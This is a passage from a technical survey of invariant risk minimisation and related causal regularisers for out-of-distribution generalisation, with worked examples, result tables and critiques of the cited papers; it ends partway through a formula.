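The coloured digits have a single spurious feature, but photographs may have hundreds. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) showed how much the number of spurious features matters. In the paper's model, the label is +1 or −1, and every feature is normally distributed around a mean that depends on the label. For a given label, the means of the spurious features vary between environments, while those of the invariant features stay the same.

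When the observed data are a linear mixture of causal and spurious features, a linear invariant risk minimisation (IRM) solution provably ignores all the spurious features if there are more environments than spurious features. Otherwise, the IRM optimum relies on some of them.

A small case shows why. Suppose there are two spurious features, each with noise of variance 1, and write y for the label.

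| Environment | Mean of first feature | Mean of second feature | Mean of their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | y | 0.5y | 1.5y |
| Training 2 | 0.5y | y | 1.5y |
| New | −y | −0.5y | −1.5y |

The spurious features each change their relation to the label between the two training environments, but the relation of their sum to the label stays the same. The best final weight on the sum is therefore the same in both environments, so IRM accepts it, although the sum predicts the wrong class in the new environment. Each training environment adds one equation that such a combination must satisfy, and each spurious feature adds one unknown, so a solution exists until the equations outnumber the unknowns. Rosenfeld and colleagues also showed that a predictor using only spurious features can satisfy IRM's constraint and be more accurate in training than the best invariant predictor.

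The guarantee that Arjovsky and colleagues proved for linear regression is more demanding. It requires about d − r + d/r environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of the representation, roughly the number of independent features it keeps. For 1,000 inputs and a rank of 10, that is 1,090 environments. They considered this pessimistic because two or three were enough in their experiments. In one set of simulations with ten causes, ten effects and three environments, IRM recovered the weights more accurately than both ERM and invariant causal prediction in every variant they tried. However, those environments differed only in the size of the noise, a much simpler change than hundreds of features varying separately.

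### Predictors that pass without being invariant

The derivative in IRMv1 is a weaker test than the original constraint. For squared error, true invariance requires examples with the same features Φ to have the same average target in every environment. The derivative adds up errors over all examples, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a case where this does harm. They reduced the coloured digits to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. The shape bit differs from the label 10% of the time in every environment. The colour bit differs from it 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The losses below are half the mean squared error.

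| Predictor | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, original constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, linear final layer | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The linear version, which IRMv1 approximates, has a higher test loss than ERM. In the first environment, it predicts 0.956 when shape and colour agree, but the correct average is 0.946. When they disagree, it predicts 0.294, but the correct average is 0.385. Its predictions are slightly too high on the common cases and much too low on the rare ones, and the two errors cancel in the derivative. The same happens in the second environment.

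All three trained predictors still classify every example the same way, because each gives shape more weight than colour. The harm is to the model's confidence, which matters to a doctor who acts on a probability but does not change the score on a benchmark that counts correct answers. Adding environments of the same kind does not help. Kamath and colleagues proved that the linear version can miss the invariant predictor even with infinitely many environments.

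Arjovsky and colleagues noticed that non-invariant predictors could have zero penalty. They expected the ordinary loss term to rule most of them out, but left the question open. The two-bit example shows that the ordinary loss can instead favour such a predictor, because it makes the model use colour. Kamath and colleagues also found that IRM is very sensitive to sampling, because a predictor that is exactly invariant in the population is usually not so in a finite dataset.

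Large networks can satisfy the penalty in another way. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a non-linear predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training data and behaves like ERM everywhere else. The share of training examples on which it differs from the ideal predictor shrinks exponentially with the number of spurious features. With 100 spurious features and one natural choice of constants, that share is below four in a million, and the penalty is tiny as a result. In an environment far enough from the training ones, the predictor matches ERM on nearly every example, and if the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough, its error rate is about 97.5% or higher. The construction carries over to V-REx and similar penalties. It shows only that such solutions exist, and ordinary training may not find them.

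If a network fits every training label exactly, neither the IRM penalty nor the penalty on the variance of the environment losses influences which features it uses. When f = Y on every example, f(Y − f) is zero, and so is the IRM penalty. The environment losses are also all zero, so their variance is zero.

### Repairs

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) studies classification tasks where the invariant features fully determine the label. Many image tasks come close to this, though the coloured digits don't, because their labels are noisy. If a cow's shape always determines the label, a classifier can also use a small contribution from the grass without making any training errors in any country, so invariance gives no reason to remove it. The grass causes errors only when its contribution outweighs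 that of the shape.

To fix this, Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the representation keeps about the input. The grass adds information without reducing the error, so the bottleneck favours dropping it. They proved that combining the bottleneck with invariance fixes key failures of this kind and still succeeds where IRM does when the invariant features leave some uncertainty about the label. They also proved that linear classification needs much stronger limits on how the data may shift than linear regression does, and that generalisation is impossible without those limits.

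These penalties can also make a model discard too much information. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sufficient conditions for generalisation from necessary ones. One sufficient condition is that the training environments cover every combination of causal and spurious features, which nobody can verify with a handful of environments. One necessary condition is that the representation keeps all the information about the causal features. A penalty designed to meet a sufficient condition can violate a necessary one. For example, if body shape is enough to recognise every cow in training, a penalised network may ignore horns and then fail on a cow whose body is hidden behind a wall.

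Vuong and colleagues argue that this helps explain why ensembles, which combine several trained models or average their weights, have beaten ERM by a large margin on benchmarks where invariance penalties have not done so consistently. Their method aligns representations within subspaces to keep the causal information, and they report that it did best in every setting they tested. Their analysis assumes that the label does not influence the spurious features, so it does not cover the coloured digits.

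Subspace alignment is a reasonable candidate for the best recent variant, but nothing from 2025 or 2026 has clearly replaced the original penalties, and new applications still start from them. *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) uses the IRM framework to edit models that handle both text and images. *RMBRec* (2026), on recommender systems, compares three penalties and describes V-REx as the more stable and practical choice. It ranks a version it calls IRMv2 last and attributes this to the final layer being fixed at 1, but the original IRMv1 also fixes that layer, so the ranking is hard to interpret.

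*Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (2026) trains a model to generate outcomes under interventions that did not take place, using a penalty applied to pairs of environments. It proves that the model approaches the best invariant generator in its class, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the training problem identifies a causal invariance.

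On real datasets, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) usually performs about as well as empirical risk minimisation (ERM). When the target causes its features, IRM may enforce the wrong condition.

### When nobody recorded the environments

Many datasets come without environment labels. Splitting the data at random does not help, because both halves follow the same distribution. Peters and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds when the data are split on any variable that the target does not influence, directly or indirectly. If the target is a disease, for example, the data could be split by admission date, provided that admission precedes the disease, but not by length of stay, which the disease affects.

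A different approach infers the environments from the mistakes of a deliberately biased reference model. One version works like this:

1. Divide the examples at random into groups A and B.
2. Train the reference model on group A with the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a positive constant. Compared with the usual logarithmic loss, this multiplies each example's gradient by p^q, so examples the model already gets right have more influence.
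3. Put each example in A if the model's prediction fits its label, and in B if the opposite prediction fits better.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then treat A and B as two environments for IRM or V-REx.

The procedure assumes that networks learn spurious features first because they are simpler. If this holds for the coloured digits, the reference model learns colour. Colour then always matches the label in group A and never in group B, while shape matches it 75% of the time in both. The groups differ far more than the original environments, where colour matched the label 80% and 90% of the time, so the penalty should easily remove the model's reliance on colour.

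Suppose instead that the reference model learns shape first. Shape then always matches the label in A and never in B, while colour matches it 85% of the time in both. The penalty therefore removes shape and keeps colour, which is the wrong result. The algorithm and data are the same as before, and only the order of learning differs. A reference model that learns some of each feature gives a muddled split. The groups also depend on the label by construction, so the guarantee for splits on variables unaffected by the label does not apply. Arjovsky and colleagues warn more generally that splitting on arbitrary variables can create spurious correlations and destroy the desired invariance.

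Prior knowledge can replace multiple training environments. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, alter inputs in ways that preserve the causal feature, and penalise the model when its output differs between an original example and its altered copy. For the coloured digits, this would mean repainting each image in the other colour. They proved that if one knows all such transformations, or a suitable subset of them, a single environment is enough to find a predictor with the lowest worst-case error. When several environments are available, they train a generative network to translate images from one to another and use its output as the altered copies.

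The user has to identify correctly which changes do not alter the correct label. Wang and colleagues give rotating handwritten digits as an example of such a change, but rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9.

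## Regularisers for targets that cause their features

In some tasks, every available feature is an effect of the target, as when a doctor diagnoses a disease from its symptoms. The same is true of much of image recognition, where an animal's species produces its shape. A method that keeps only direct causes would discard all of these features, so the aim is instead to keep the effects that the target produces in the same way everywhere and to drop those whose link with the target varies.

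IRM can enforce the wrong condition when the target causes its features. In the earlier example of two clinics, ill people cough at the same rate in both, and so do healthy people, but a cough is weaker evidence of illness where illness is rarer. No single final layer is best for both clinics, so IRM rejects the cough as a feature. Comparing ill patients across the clinics, and healthy patients separately, would show that the cough is stable.

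### Counterfactual invariance

Jiang and Veitch, in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, define the goal using a concept that Veitch and other colleagues introduced in 2021. Let Z be an attribute that should not affect the prediction, such as the background of a photograph. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been if the attribute had taken the value z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

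f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

A counterfactually invariant cow classifier gives the same output for the same cow on grass and on sand. Ordinary data cannot confirm this invariance, because each photograph has only one background. But the causal graph implies statistical independences that any such classifier must satisfy, and a training penalty can measure those. If the target causes the features, and a hidden common cause links the target to Z (here, the background), the prediction must be independent of Z given the target. Some predictors satisfy this condition and still respond to Z, so enforcing it does not guarantee counterfactual invariance.

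Suppose the environments differ only in the distribution of that hidden common cause, and the classes are equally common in all of them. The counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest loss in one training environment then has the lowest loss of any such predictor in every environment.

### Why the penalty must take the label into account

Suppose that two classes are equally common and that colour matches the class 90% of the time, with class 1 mostly red and class 0 mostly green. A predictor that uses only shape is right 75% of the time, independently of colour given the label. Its output still correlates with colour, because most red items belong to class 1:

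```
red items assigned to class 1:    0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70
green items assigned to class 1:  0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.30
```

A penalty on unconditional dependence between prediction and colour would push training away from this predictor, but a penalty on their dependence given the label would not, because its predictions do not depend on colour within each class. Among both red and green items, it assigns 75% of those truly in class 1 and 25% of those truly in class 0 to class 1.

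Enforcing plain independence would greatly reduce accuracy here. To assign equal shares of red and green items to class 1, an informative predictor has to use colour to cancel out the difference in their shapes. The best predictor from shape and colour that meets this requirement is only about 56% accurate in training.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

One way to build the penalty is with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much two groups of points differ. It is the largest gap between the groups' averages of any function in a chosen class. In practice the class comes from a kernel k, a similarity score that is highest for identical points, and the squared MMD is

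average k within group 1 + average k within group 2 − 2 · average k between the groups

Take the red and green items as the groups, and let k be 1 if two predictions agree and 0 if they differ. The squared MMD is then:

| Predictor | All items | Class 1 only | Class 0 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses shape | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses colour | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A conditional penalty computes the MMD within each class and sums the results. Implementations apply it to the network's internal representation or raw outputs, with a kernel that decreases smoothly with distance.

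Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, tested this conditional penalty as a baseline. Their own method uses the plain MMD but first reweights the data so that the label y and the attribute v become independent. Each example gets the weight

u(y, v) = P(y) · P(v) / P(y, v)

In the colour example, an item whose colour matches its class gets a weight of 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56, and a mismatched item gets 0.25/0.05 = 5. After weighting, the shape predictor assigns half the red items and half the green items to class 1, so the plain penalty is zero. The same weights apply to the prediction loss.

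Both versions require the attribute's value for every training example, but not at deployment. They also require every combination of label and attribute value to occur in the data.

Makar and colleagues tried the methods on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the attribute. In the training data, 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. In the shifted test data, half of each group had it.

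| Method | AUC, shifted data | AUC, data like training |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting and plain MMD | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| MMD within label groups | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Plain MMD without weighting | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Weighting alone | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary training | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Weighting alone provided about half of the gain over ordinary training. The gain is uncertain because there were only five runs and the ordinary model's score had a standard error of 0.066.

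Makar and colleagues suggest that the conditional penalty scored lower, despite enforcing the right independence, because small batches make it hard to estimate. From the proportions they give, healthy women made up only 2.5% of the training data, so a batch of 64 images would contain one or two of them. Weighting does not remove this scarcity. Each healthy woman gets a weight of 7, so a few images can strongly influence the model.

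The MMD can also be close to zero on the training data but much larger on new data. Makar and colleagues therefore discard every model whose weighted MMD on validation data differs significantly from zero, then choose the best-performing model from the rest.

### Continuous targets and attributes

Grouping examples by label does not work when the target is continuous, such as an angle, because few examples share exactly the same value. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (Pogodin, Deka and colleagues, 2022) introduces a penalty for this case, called CIRCE, which compares the representation with the part of the attribute that the target does not predict.

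The colour example shows the idea in its simplest form. Code red as 1 and green as 0. The expected colour in class 1 is 0.9, so a red item has a residual of 0.1 and a green item has a residual of −0.9. Multiply each item's prediction by its residual and average over class 1:

```
uses shape:   0.9 × 0.75 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0
uses colour:  0.9 × 1 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0 × 0.9 = 0.09
```

CIRCE replaces the raw values with kernel features, which also capture curved relations:

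1. Before training, use held-out data to fit a regression that predicts the kernel features of the attribute from the target.
2. For each example i, subtract the predicted features from the actual ones to get a residual rᵢ.
3. For each batch of B examples, with representations φᵢ and targets yᵢ, compute the penalty

(1 / (B(B − 1))) · Σᵢⱼ k(φᵢ, φⱼ) · k(yᵢ, yⱼ) · ⟨rᵢ, rⱼ⟩

4. Add a multiple of this to the prediction loss.

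With a rich enough kernel, the exact value of CIRCE is zero only if the representation is independent of the attribute given the target. CIRCE's regression does not involve the network, so it needs fitting only once. HSCIC, an earlier kernel penalty, needs three regressions, two of which must be refitted on every batch.

Pogodin and colleagues tested CIRCE on simulated images in which the target was an object's vertical position and the misleading clue was its horizontal position. When the two positions were nonlinearly related, CIRCE had the lowest error on shifted data, followed by HSCIC. A penalty based on ordinary residuals did poorly because the residuals determined the horizontal position but were uncorrelated with it. On photographs of faces, with camera angle as the target and lighting as the misleading clue, CIRCE had only a small advantage over HSCIC.

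Invariance can increase prediction error on data like the training data. In one simple simulation, CIRCE reduced the effect of the attribute on the predictions from 0.18 to almost zero, but the mean squared error rose from 0.0002 to 0.197. The other two penalties increased the error by nearly the same amount.

Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2025), in *DISCO*, use distances instead of kernel regressions. For each target value in the batch, their penalty gives more weight to examples with similar targets. It then measures whether examples with very different predictions also tend to have very different attributes. With weighted averages throughout, the measure is S₁ + S₂ − 2S₃:

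- S₁ is the average, over pairs of examples, of the distance between their predictions times the distance between their attributes.
- S₂ is the average distance between predictions times the average distance between attributes.
- S₃ takes each example's average distance to the others in prediction and in attribute, multiplies the two, and averages over examples.

The penalty averages this measure over the target values in the batch. It has one setting to tune besides its strength, compared with three for CIRCE. However, the computation it requires grows with the cube of the batch size, compared with the square for CIRCE.

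DISCO, CIRCE and HSCIC performed about equally well on the two image tasks that Kavak and colleagues took from the CIRCE paper. In a task with simulated 3D objects, the target was the rotation angle, and the five unwanted attributes included brightness and size. DISCO did slightly better than HSCIC on this task, and CIRCE did poorly.

### When nobody recorded the attribute

All of these penalties need someone to identify the misleading attribute and record it. The method of Jiang and Veitch, called ACTIR, needs data from several environments instead. It learns two sets of features, g for the stable effects and h for the unstable ones. The prediction in environment e is

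f_e(X) = g(X) + M_e · h(X)

where M_e is a matrix of weights that may differ between environments. If g and h depend only on the stable and unstable parts of the input respectively, the causal graph implies that they are independent given the label. ACTIR penalises the average of g times the residual of h, where the residual is h minus its average in that class. This is the same simple calculation as in the colour example, with h in place of the recorded colour. It detects only linear dependence.

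The training loss rewards accuracy both for g alone and for the full prediction in each environment. Another term, modelled on IRM's gradient penalty, keeps each M_e close to its best value. In a new environment, the user can apply g unchanged or refit the last layer on a few labelled examples.

Jiang and Veitch tested ACTIR on a version of the coloured digits where colour matched the label 95% and 70% of the time in the two training sets and 10% of the time in the test set. They also tested it on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images where the task is to detect tumours in images from a hospital that was not in the training data.

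| Method | Coloured digits | Coloured digits, after 10 labelled examples | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.2% | 27.3% | 70.8% |
| IRM | 60.0% | 60.2% | 71.6% |
| ACTIR | 70.3% | 85.3% | 77.7% |

The result after ten examples shows the benefit of learning the unstable features separately. Colour is more informative than shape once the model has learned that colour's correlation with the label has reversed. The digit results depend on favourable tuning, though, because colour matched the label only 20% of the time in the validation data. The Camelyon17 comparison is more realistic, since its validation data came from another hospital. The seven-point gain there comes from five runs, with standard errors of about two points for each method.

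A similar penalty can serve a different aim. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, consider inputs that mix causes of the target with effects of it, and they want to keep all the causes and none of the effects. IRM's constraint can accept a model that has found only some of the causes. They therefore learn a second representation for the effects and require the two to be independent given the label and the environment. In each environment, the loss is

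α · loss of the causal part + (1 − α) · loss of both parts together + λ · IRM penalty + β · dependence between the parts

The dependence term is a kernel measure called HSIC, averaged over the classes. Salaudeen and Koyejo proved that the exact conditions behind this loss recover the full set of causes. In their experiments, the method had similar average accuracy to other methods and higher accuracy in the worst environment. It needs enough examples of each class in each environment to estimate the dependence. It does not help when all the features are effects, because the causal part would then be empty.

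### Choosing the penalty from the causal graph

The right penalty depends on how the attribute came to correlate with the label. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) works this out for graphs in which the stable features cause the label, as when a person labels a picture by its shape. The first row below adds the case where the label causes the shape.

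| Shape and label | Why colour correlates with the label | Shape is independent of colour |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes shape | Hidden common cause | Given the label |
| Shape causes label | Label influences colour | Given the label |
| Shape causes label | Hidden common cause | Without conditioning |
| Shape causes label | Selection of examples | Given the label |

The third row differs because the shape and the hidden cause both influence the label. Suppose an item is in class 1 although its shape suggests class 0. The hidden cause probably pushed it into class 1, and that cause also makes it more likely to be red. Shape and colour are therefore related among items with the same label, even if unrelated overall. A penalty on dependence given the label would wrongly push the model away from shape.

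Kaur and colleagues proved that no single independence condition is valid for every graph of this kind, so an algorithm with one fixed penalty must fail on some datasets. They also found that the condition may need to include the environment. For example, if one hospital sees more women than another, the stable features differ between hospitals, so the penalty should compare patients only within the same hospital.

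Their method, CACM, asks the user how each attribute relates to the label and then applies the matching MMD penalty. Data can show whether an attribute correlates with the label, but finding out why usually takes outside knowledge. Kaur and colleagues compared four penalties on photographs of toys in which the lighting correlated with the type of toy:

| Independence from lighting | Accuracy on shifted data |
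|---|---|
| Without conditioning | 72.7% |
| Given the environment | 76.2% |
| Given the label | 79.7% |
| Given the label and environment | 85.4% |

The last condition is the correct one for these data because each environment contained different toys. Even the wrong penalties improved on ERM's 65.5% accuracy, but their strength needed careful tuning, and accuracy fell below 40% when one was too strong.

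On the coloured digits, CACM scored 70.4%, compared with 30.9% for ERM and 50.0% for IRM. The comparison is unequal because only CACM used colour labels. MMD within label groups scored only 29.4% when it compared environments instead of colours, so the colour labels probably account for most of CACM's advantage. Kaur and colleagues also tuned every method on validation data that resembled the test data. When both the colours and the rotation of the digits shifted, CACM's accuracy fell to 54.1%, only slightly better than guessing.

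### Learning which graph applies

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to choose the condition automatically. Their method, SaCRL, considers three possible graphs and measures how far the current representation violates the condition for each:

1. The representation is independent of the environment given the label.
2. The label is independent of the environment given the representation, which is IRM's condition.
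3. The representation is independent of the environment.

SaCRL penalises a soft minimum of the three violations V₁, V₂ and V₃. Condition k influences training in proportion to exp(−βVₖ), so the condition with the smallest violation has the most influence. β starts low so that all three conditions influence training early on, and then rises gradually. The reasoning is that a representation can satisfy the right condition and still predict well, whereas satisfying a wrong one requires discarding useful information.

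With simulated data from the anticausal graph, SaCRL chose correctly in 68% of runs with 500 examples and in 95% with 5,000. It chose what Behnam and Wang consider the right graph for the coloured digits in 92% of runs. Its accuracy with reversed colours was higher than that of the other methods they tested:

| Method | Accuracy, reversed colours |
|---|---|
| SaCRL | 45.2% |
| ERM | 27.2% |
| V-REx | 24.3% |
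| IRM | 21.3% |
| CIRCE | 10.3% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so SaCRL reduced reliance on colour without producing a useful classifier. Behnam and Wang chose the penalty's strength using accuracy in the test environment, which favours their method. Results for every method except CIRCE varied by about ten points between runs.

They attribute IRM's low score to its using the wrong condition, but this is doubtful. The classes are balanced, and shape is equally reliable in both training environments, so a representation of shape alone satisfies all three conditions. IRM also reached 66.9% in the original experiment with these colour probabilities. CIRCE enforces the condition that SaCRL usually selected, yet it had the lowest score. The scores therefore more likely reflect how well each penalty trained than the choice of graph.

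With the main image network fixed, SaCRL's average accuracy was 2.1 to 4.4 points higher than ERM's on three collections of ordinary and stylised images. In a smaller test that retrained the whole network and held out photographs, SaCRL scored 95.0% and ERM scored 95.1%. On PACS, which combines photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the graph SaCRL selected changed with the type of image held out. Statistical tests rejected all three conditions each time, so the selected graph was at best an approximation.

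## Learning features without labels

The penalties described so far relate features to a known target, such as a diagnosis. But networks often learn features from unlabelled data, before anyone chooses a target. Without a target, a feature has to be called causal relative to something else. This can be another learned feature, in which case the question is which of the two influences the other. It can be the target of a later task, which the designer has to anticipate. It can also be a change in the data, such as a new environment or an edited copy of an image, which shows what stays the same.

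A single unlabelled dataset is not enough to recover the variables that produced it. Suppose two independent standard normal variables, A and B, determine everything in a set of images. The combinations (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2 are also independent and standard normal, so a network that finds them describes the data exactly as well as one that finds A and B. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma et al., 2021) cites a general result that the true variables cannot be recovered from such a dataset without further assumptions when an unknown nonlinear function maps them to the data.

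### When unlabelled data can help

Schölkopf and colleagues argued in 2012 that unlabelled inputs can help when the target causes them but not when they cause the target. Suppose a disease raises a blood marker to about 10, while healthy people have values near 4. Unlabelled measurements form two clumps, and one labelled person from each is nearly enough to build a classifier. Now suppose the input is how much people smoke and the target is lung disease. A survey shows how common each level of smoking is, but if mechanisms are independent, that gives no information about how each level affects the lungs.

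The reanalysis included earlier results on 26 classification datasets. Self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled examples, did not significantly reduce the error on the three datasets where the features caused the class, but it helped on several where some feature was an effect of the class or shared a hidden cause with it. In a set of regression problems, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156) but made little difference on the nine causal ones (p = 0.65). The first p-value is the lowest that a two-sided test of this kind can give with seven datasets. Nine datasets are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The team also sorted the datasets by its own judgement.

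The argument implies that pretraining on unlabelled data should help most when the target causes the inputs, as a writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image of a 7. It should help less when the inputs cause the target, as when a model predicts a disease from its risk factors. The argument does not imply that pretraining will find stable features. If two hospital scanners leave different marks on their images, the images will also form two clusters, and a network can learn that division as readily as the one between ill and healthy patients.

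### A direction detector without a target

Lopez-Paz's 2016 proposal was to use a direction detector in this setting. One way to do it would be as follows:

1. An encoder turns each image in a batch into d features.
2. For each pair of features i and j, a frozen detector takes the scatterplot over the batch and estimates the probability pᵢⱼ that i causes j.
3. The training loss gains the term λ · average of 4pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ), in which each pair contributes 1 if the detector is undecided and 0 if it is certain.
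4. Gradients pass through the detector and change the encoder.

This would favour features whose relations have a clear direction. To favour causes or effects of a particular thing, the user could pick one feature as a stand-in for the target and score the others against it. That would be Bahadori and colleagues' hidden-unit penalty with a learned feature in place of the diagnosis. Scoring every pair would also take a lot of compute because 512 features form 130,816 pairs, so training would have to sample them.

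No published work seems to have built and tested such a penalty on unlabelled data. There are good reasons to expect trouble.

As with the hidden-unit penalty, training can change the detector's output without changing what a feature represents. When F is uniform between 0 and 1 and G = F², IGCI, which compares density with slope, correctly identifies F as the cause. If the encoder outputs F⁴ instead of F, the feature carries the same information, but G is now its square root and IGCI identifies G as the cause. Standardising each feature corrects for changes in scale but not for nonlinear transformations like this one. Schölkopf and colleagues mention a partial remedy, the post-nonlinear model, which adds noise to a function of the cause and then applies an invertible nonlinear function to the result. Apart from special cases, this model fits noisy data in only one direction, so a detector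 built on it should tolerate such transformations.

The penalty could also push the encoder to make unrelated features dependent, because a well-trained detector gives such features a probability of one half, which incurs the maximum penalty. More generally, a large encoder could produce odd scatterplots that the detector scores confidently for no good reason. Retraining the detector as the features change would not solve this, because nobody knows the true directions between learned features. A sensible check would be to score the final features with a different kind of detector that was not used in training.

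### Speed of adaptation as a signal of direction

How quickly a model adapts to a change in the data is a more reliable signal of causal structure. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with rain and umbrellas. A wet season changes how often it rains, but people still open umbrellas at the same rate when it does. A model made of P(rain) and P(umbrella | rain) therefore has to update only P(rain). A model made of P(umbrella) and P(rain | umbrella) has to update both parts, so it should need more data to adapt.

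If the cause A and the effect B each take N values, the causal model has N − 1 numbers to re-estimate after a change in P(A), while the reversed model has N² − 1. With N = 10, the counts are 9 and 99. The two models fit the original data equally well, but in 10,000 simulated runs the causal model typically adapted faster, with the largest advantage during the first 10 to 20 new examples. Adaptation speed is a much weaker signal of causal direction if the change affects P(B | A) instead, because the counts are then 90 and 99.

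To use this in training, Bengio and colleagues represent the belief that A causes B as σ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)) and minimise

R = −log[σ(γ) · L(A→B) + (1 − σ(γ)) · L(B→A)]

Each L is the product of the probabilities that a model gives to the new examples while it adapts to them one by one. The derivative of R with respect to γ is σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ), where Δ is the difference between the two log-likelihoods. If γ starts at 0 and Δ is 2, the derivative is 0.5 − 0.88 = −0.38, so gradient descent raises γ. In the simulations, the belief in the true direction approached 1 within 500 rounds of adaptation.

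The same objective can train an encoder. Bengio and colleagues mixed A and B by rotating them 45 degrees and let the encoder learn a second rotation. The encoder converged to one of the two angles that separate the variables. This is the closest existing experiment to the 2016 proposal, since a signal about causal direction shapes the features without any labels. But the encoder had only one adjustable number, the rotation angle, and the method needs data from before and after a change.

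Li, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations*, dropped the adaptation step. They train one model to predict B from A and another to predict A from B, then measure how much each model's loss rises on the new data. The direction with the smaller rise is taken as causal. In the ten-value simulation, this was right in all 100 runs after 3 iterations, compared with 33 for the original method. To train an encoder with outputs U and V, they minimise

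L(U→V) + L(V→U) + λ · min(G(U→V), G(V→U))

where L is a model's loss on the original data and G is the rise on the new data. On the rotation task, the encoder came close to the right angle in about 34 seconds instead of 319.

The shortcut introduces a bias, because a loss can rise just because outcomes become less predictable. Suppose a machine's display shows 0 when the machine is off and a random number from 1 to 4 when it is on. If the machine goes from being on 10% of the time to 50%, the average log loss for predicting the display from the machine's state rises by 0.4 · log 4 ≈ 0.55. The loss for predicting the state from the display stays at zero, because each number appears in only one state, so the method wrongly picks the display as the cause. Li and colleagues assume noiseless relations, which excludes this case. On real altitude and temperature data scaled to unit variance, their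 method worked with added noise with a standard deviation of up to 1 but failed when the noise was too large.

### Making predictions agree across changes of style

Self-supervised learning usually makes its own changes to the data, such as cropping or recolouring images. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues, 2020) interprets this practice causally and adds a penalty based on that interpretation. Its method, ReLIC, assumes that independent content and style variables produce each image and that only content influences the targets of later tasks. A change that preserves content then acts as an intervention on style.

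Since the later targets are unknown, ReLIC uses a substitute task in which every image is its own class. Given an altered copy of an image, the network has to find another altered copy of the same image among copies of other images. ReLIC's loss is the usual loss for this matching task plus α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the matching probabilities under different alterations. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ.

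An invented example shows what the second term adds. The network matches a photograph of a cow on grass against three candidates:

| Candidate | Probability, colour version | Probability, grey version |
|---|---|---|
| The same photograph | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A horse on grass | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| A cow on sand | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The matching loss is −log 0.8 in both columns, so it does not change when colour makes the cow resemble the horse. The KL divergence is 0.1 · log 3 ≈ 0.11, so the penalty pushes the network to give the resemblance the same score with and without colour. ReLIC thus applies the idea behind IRM without labels, using an image's identity in place of the label and alterations in place of environments.

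Mitrovic and colleagues proved that if a representation's predictions of the identity of individual images are invariant to changes of style, its predictions on any coarser task, such as telling dogs from giraffes, are too. The proof requires invariance to all the relevant style changes, but the network is trained only on those produced by the alterations the user chooses. The paper gives backgrounds as an example of style, yet cropping and greyscaling cannot replace the pasture behind a cow with a beach. The assumption that content and style are independent also fails for cows, since they mostly stand on grass.

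The tests used networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a linear classifier fitted to the frozen features. ImageNet-R contains artistic and other renditions of the same classes, and ImageNet-C contains corrupted photographs. SimCLR and BYOL are earlier self-supervised methods.

| Method | Error on ImageNet-R | Mean corruption error on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 63.9% | 76.7 |
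| SimCLR | 81.7% | 87.5 |
| ReLIC | 77.4% | 76.4 |
| BYOL | 77.0% | 72.3 |
| ReLIC with BYOL's architecture | 76.2% | 70.8 |

ReLIC improved considerably on SimCLR and slightly on BYOL. It did at least as well as supervised training on photographs with corruptions such as noise, but far worse on renditions, which resemble the alterations used in training less than corruptions do. As an additional loss for agents playing 57 Atari games, ReLIC produced above-human scores in 51, compared with 49 for each of three rival losses.

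### What the alterations isolate

von Kügelgen and colleagues dropped the assumption that content and style are independent and allowed content to influence style. They write an image as x = f(c, s), where c is content and s is style, and its altered copy as x̃ = f(c, s̃). The encoder g minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

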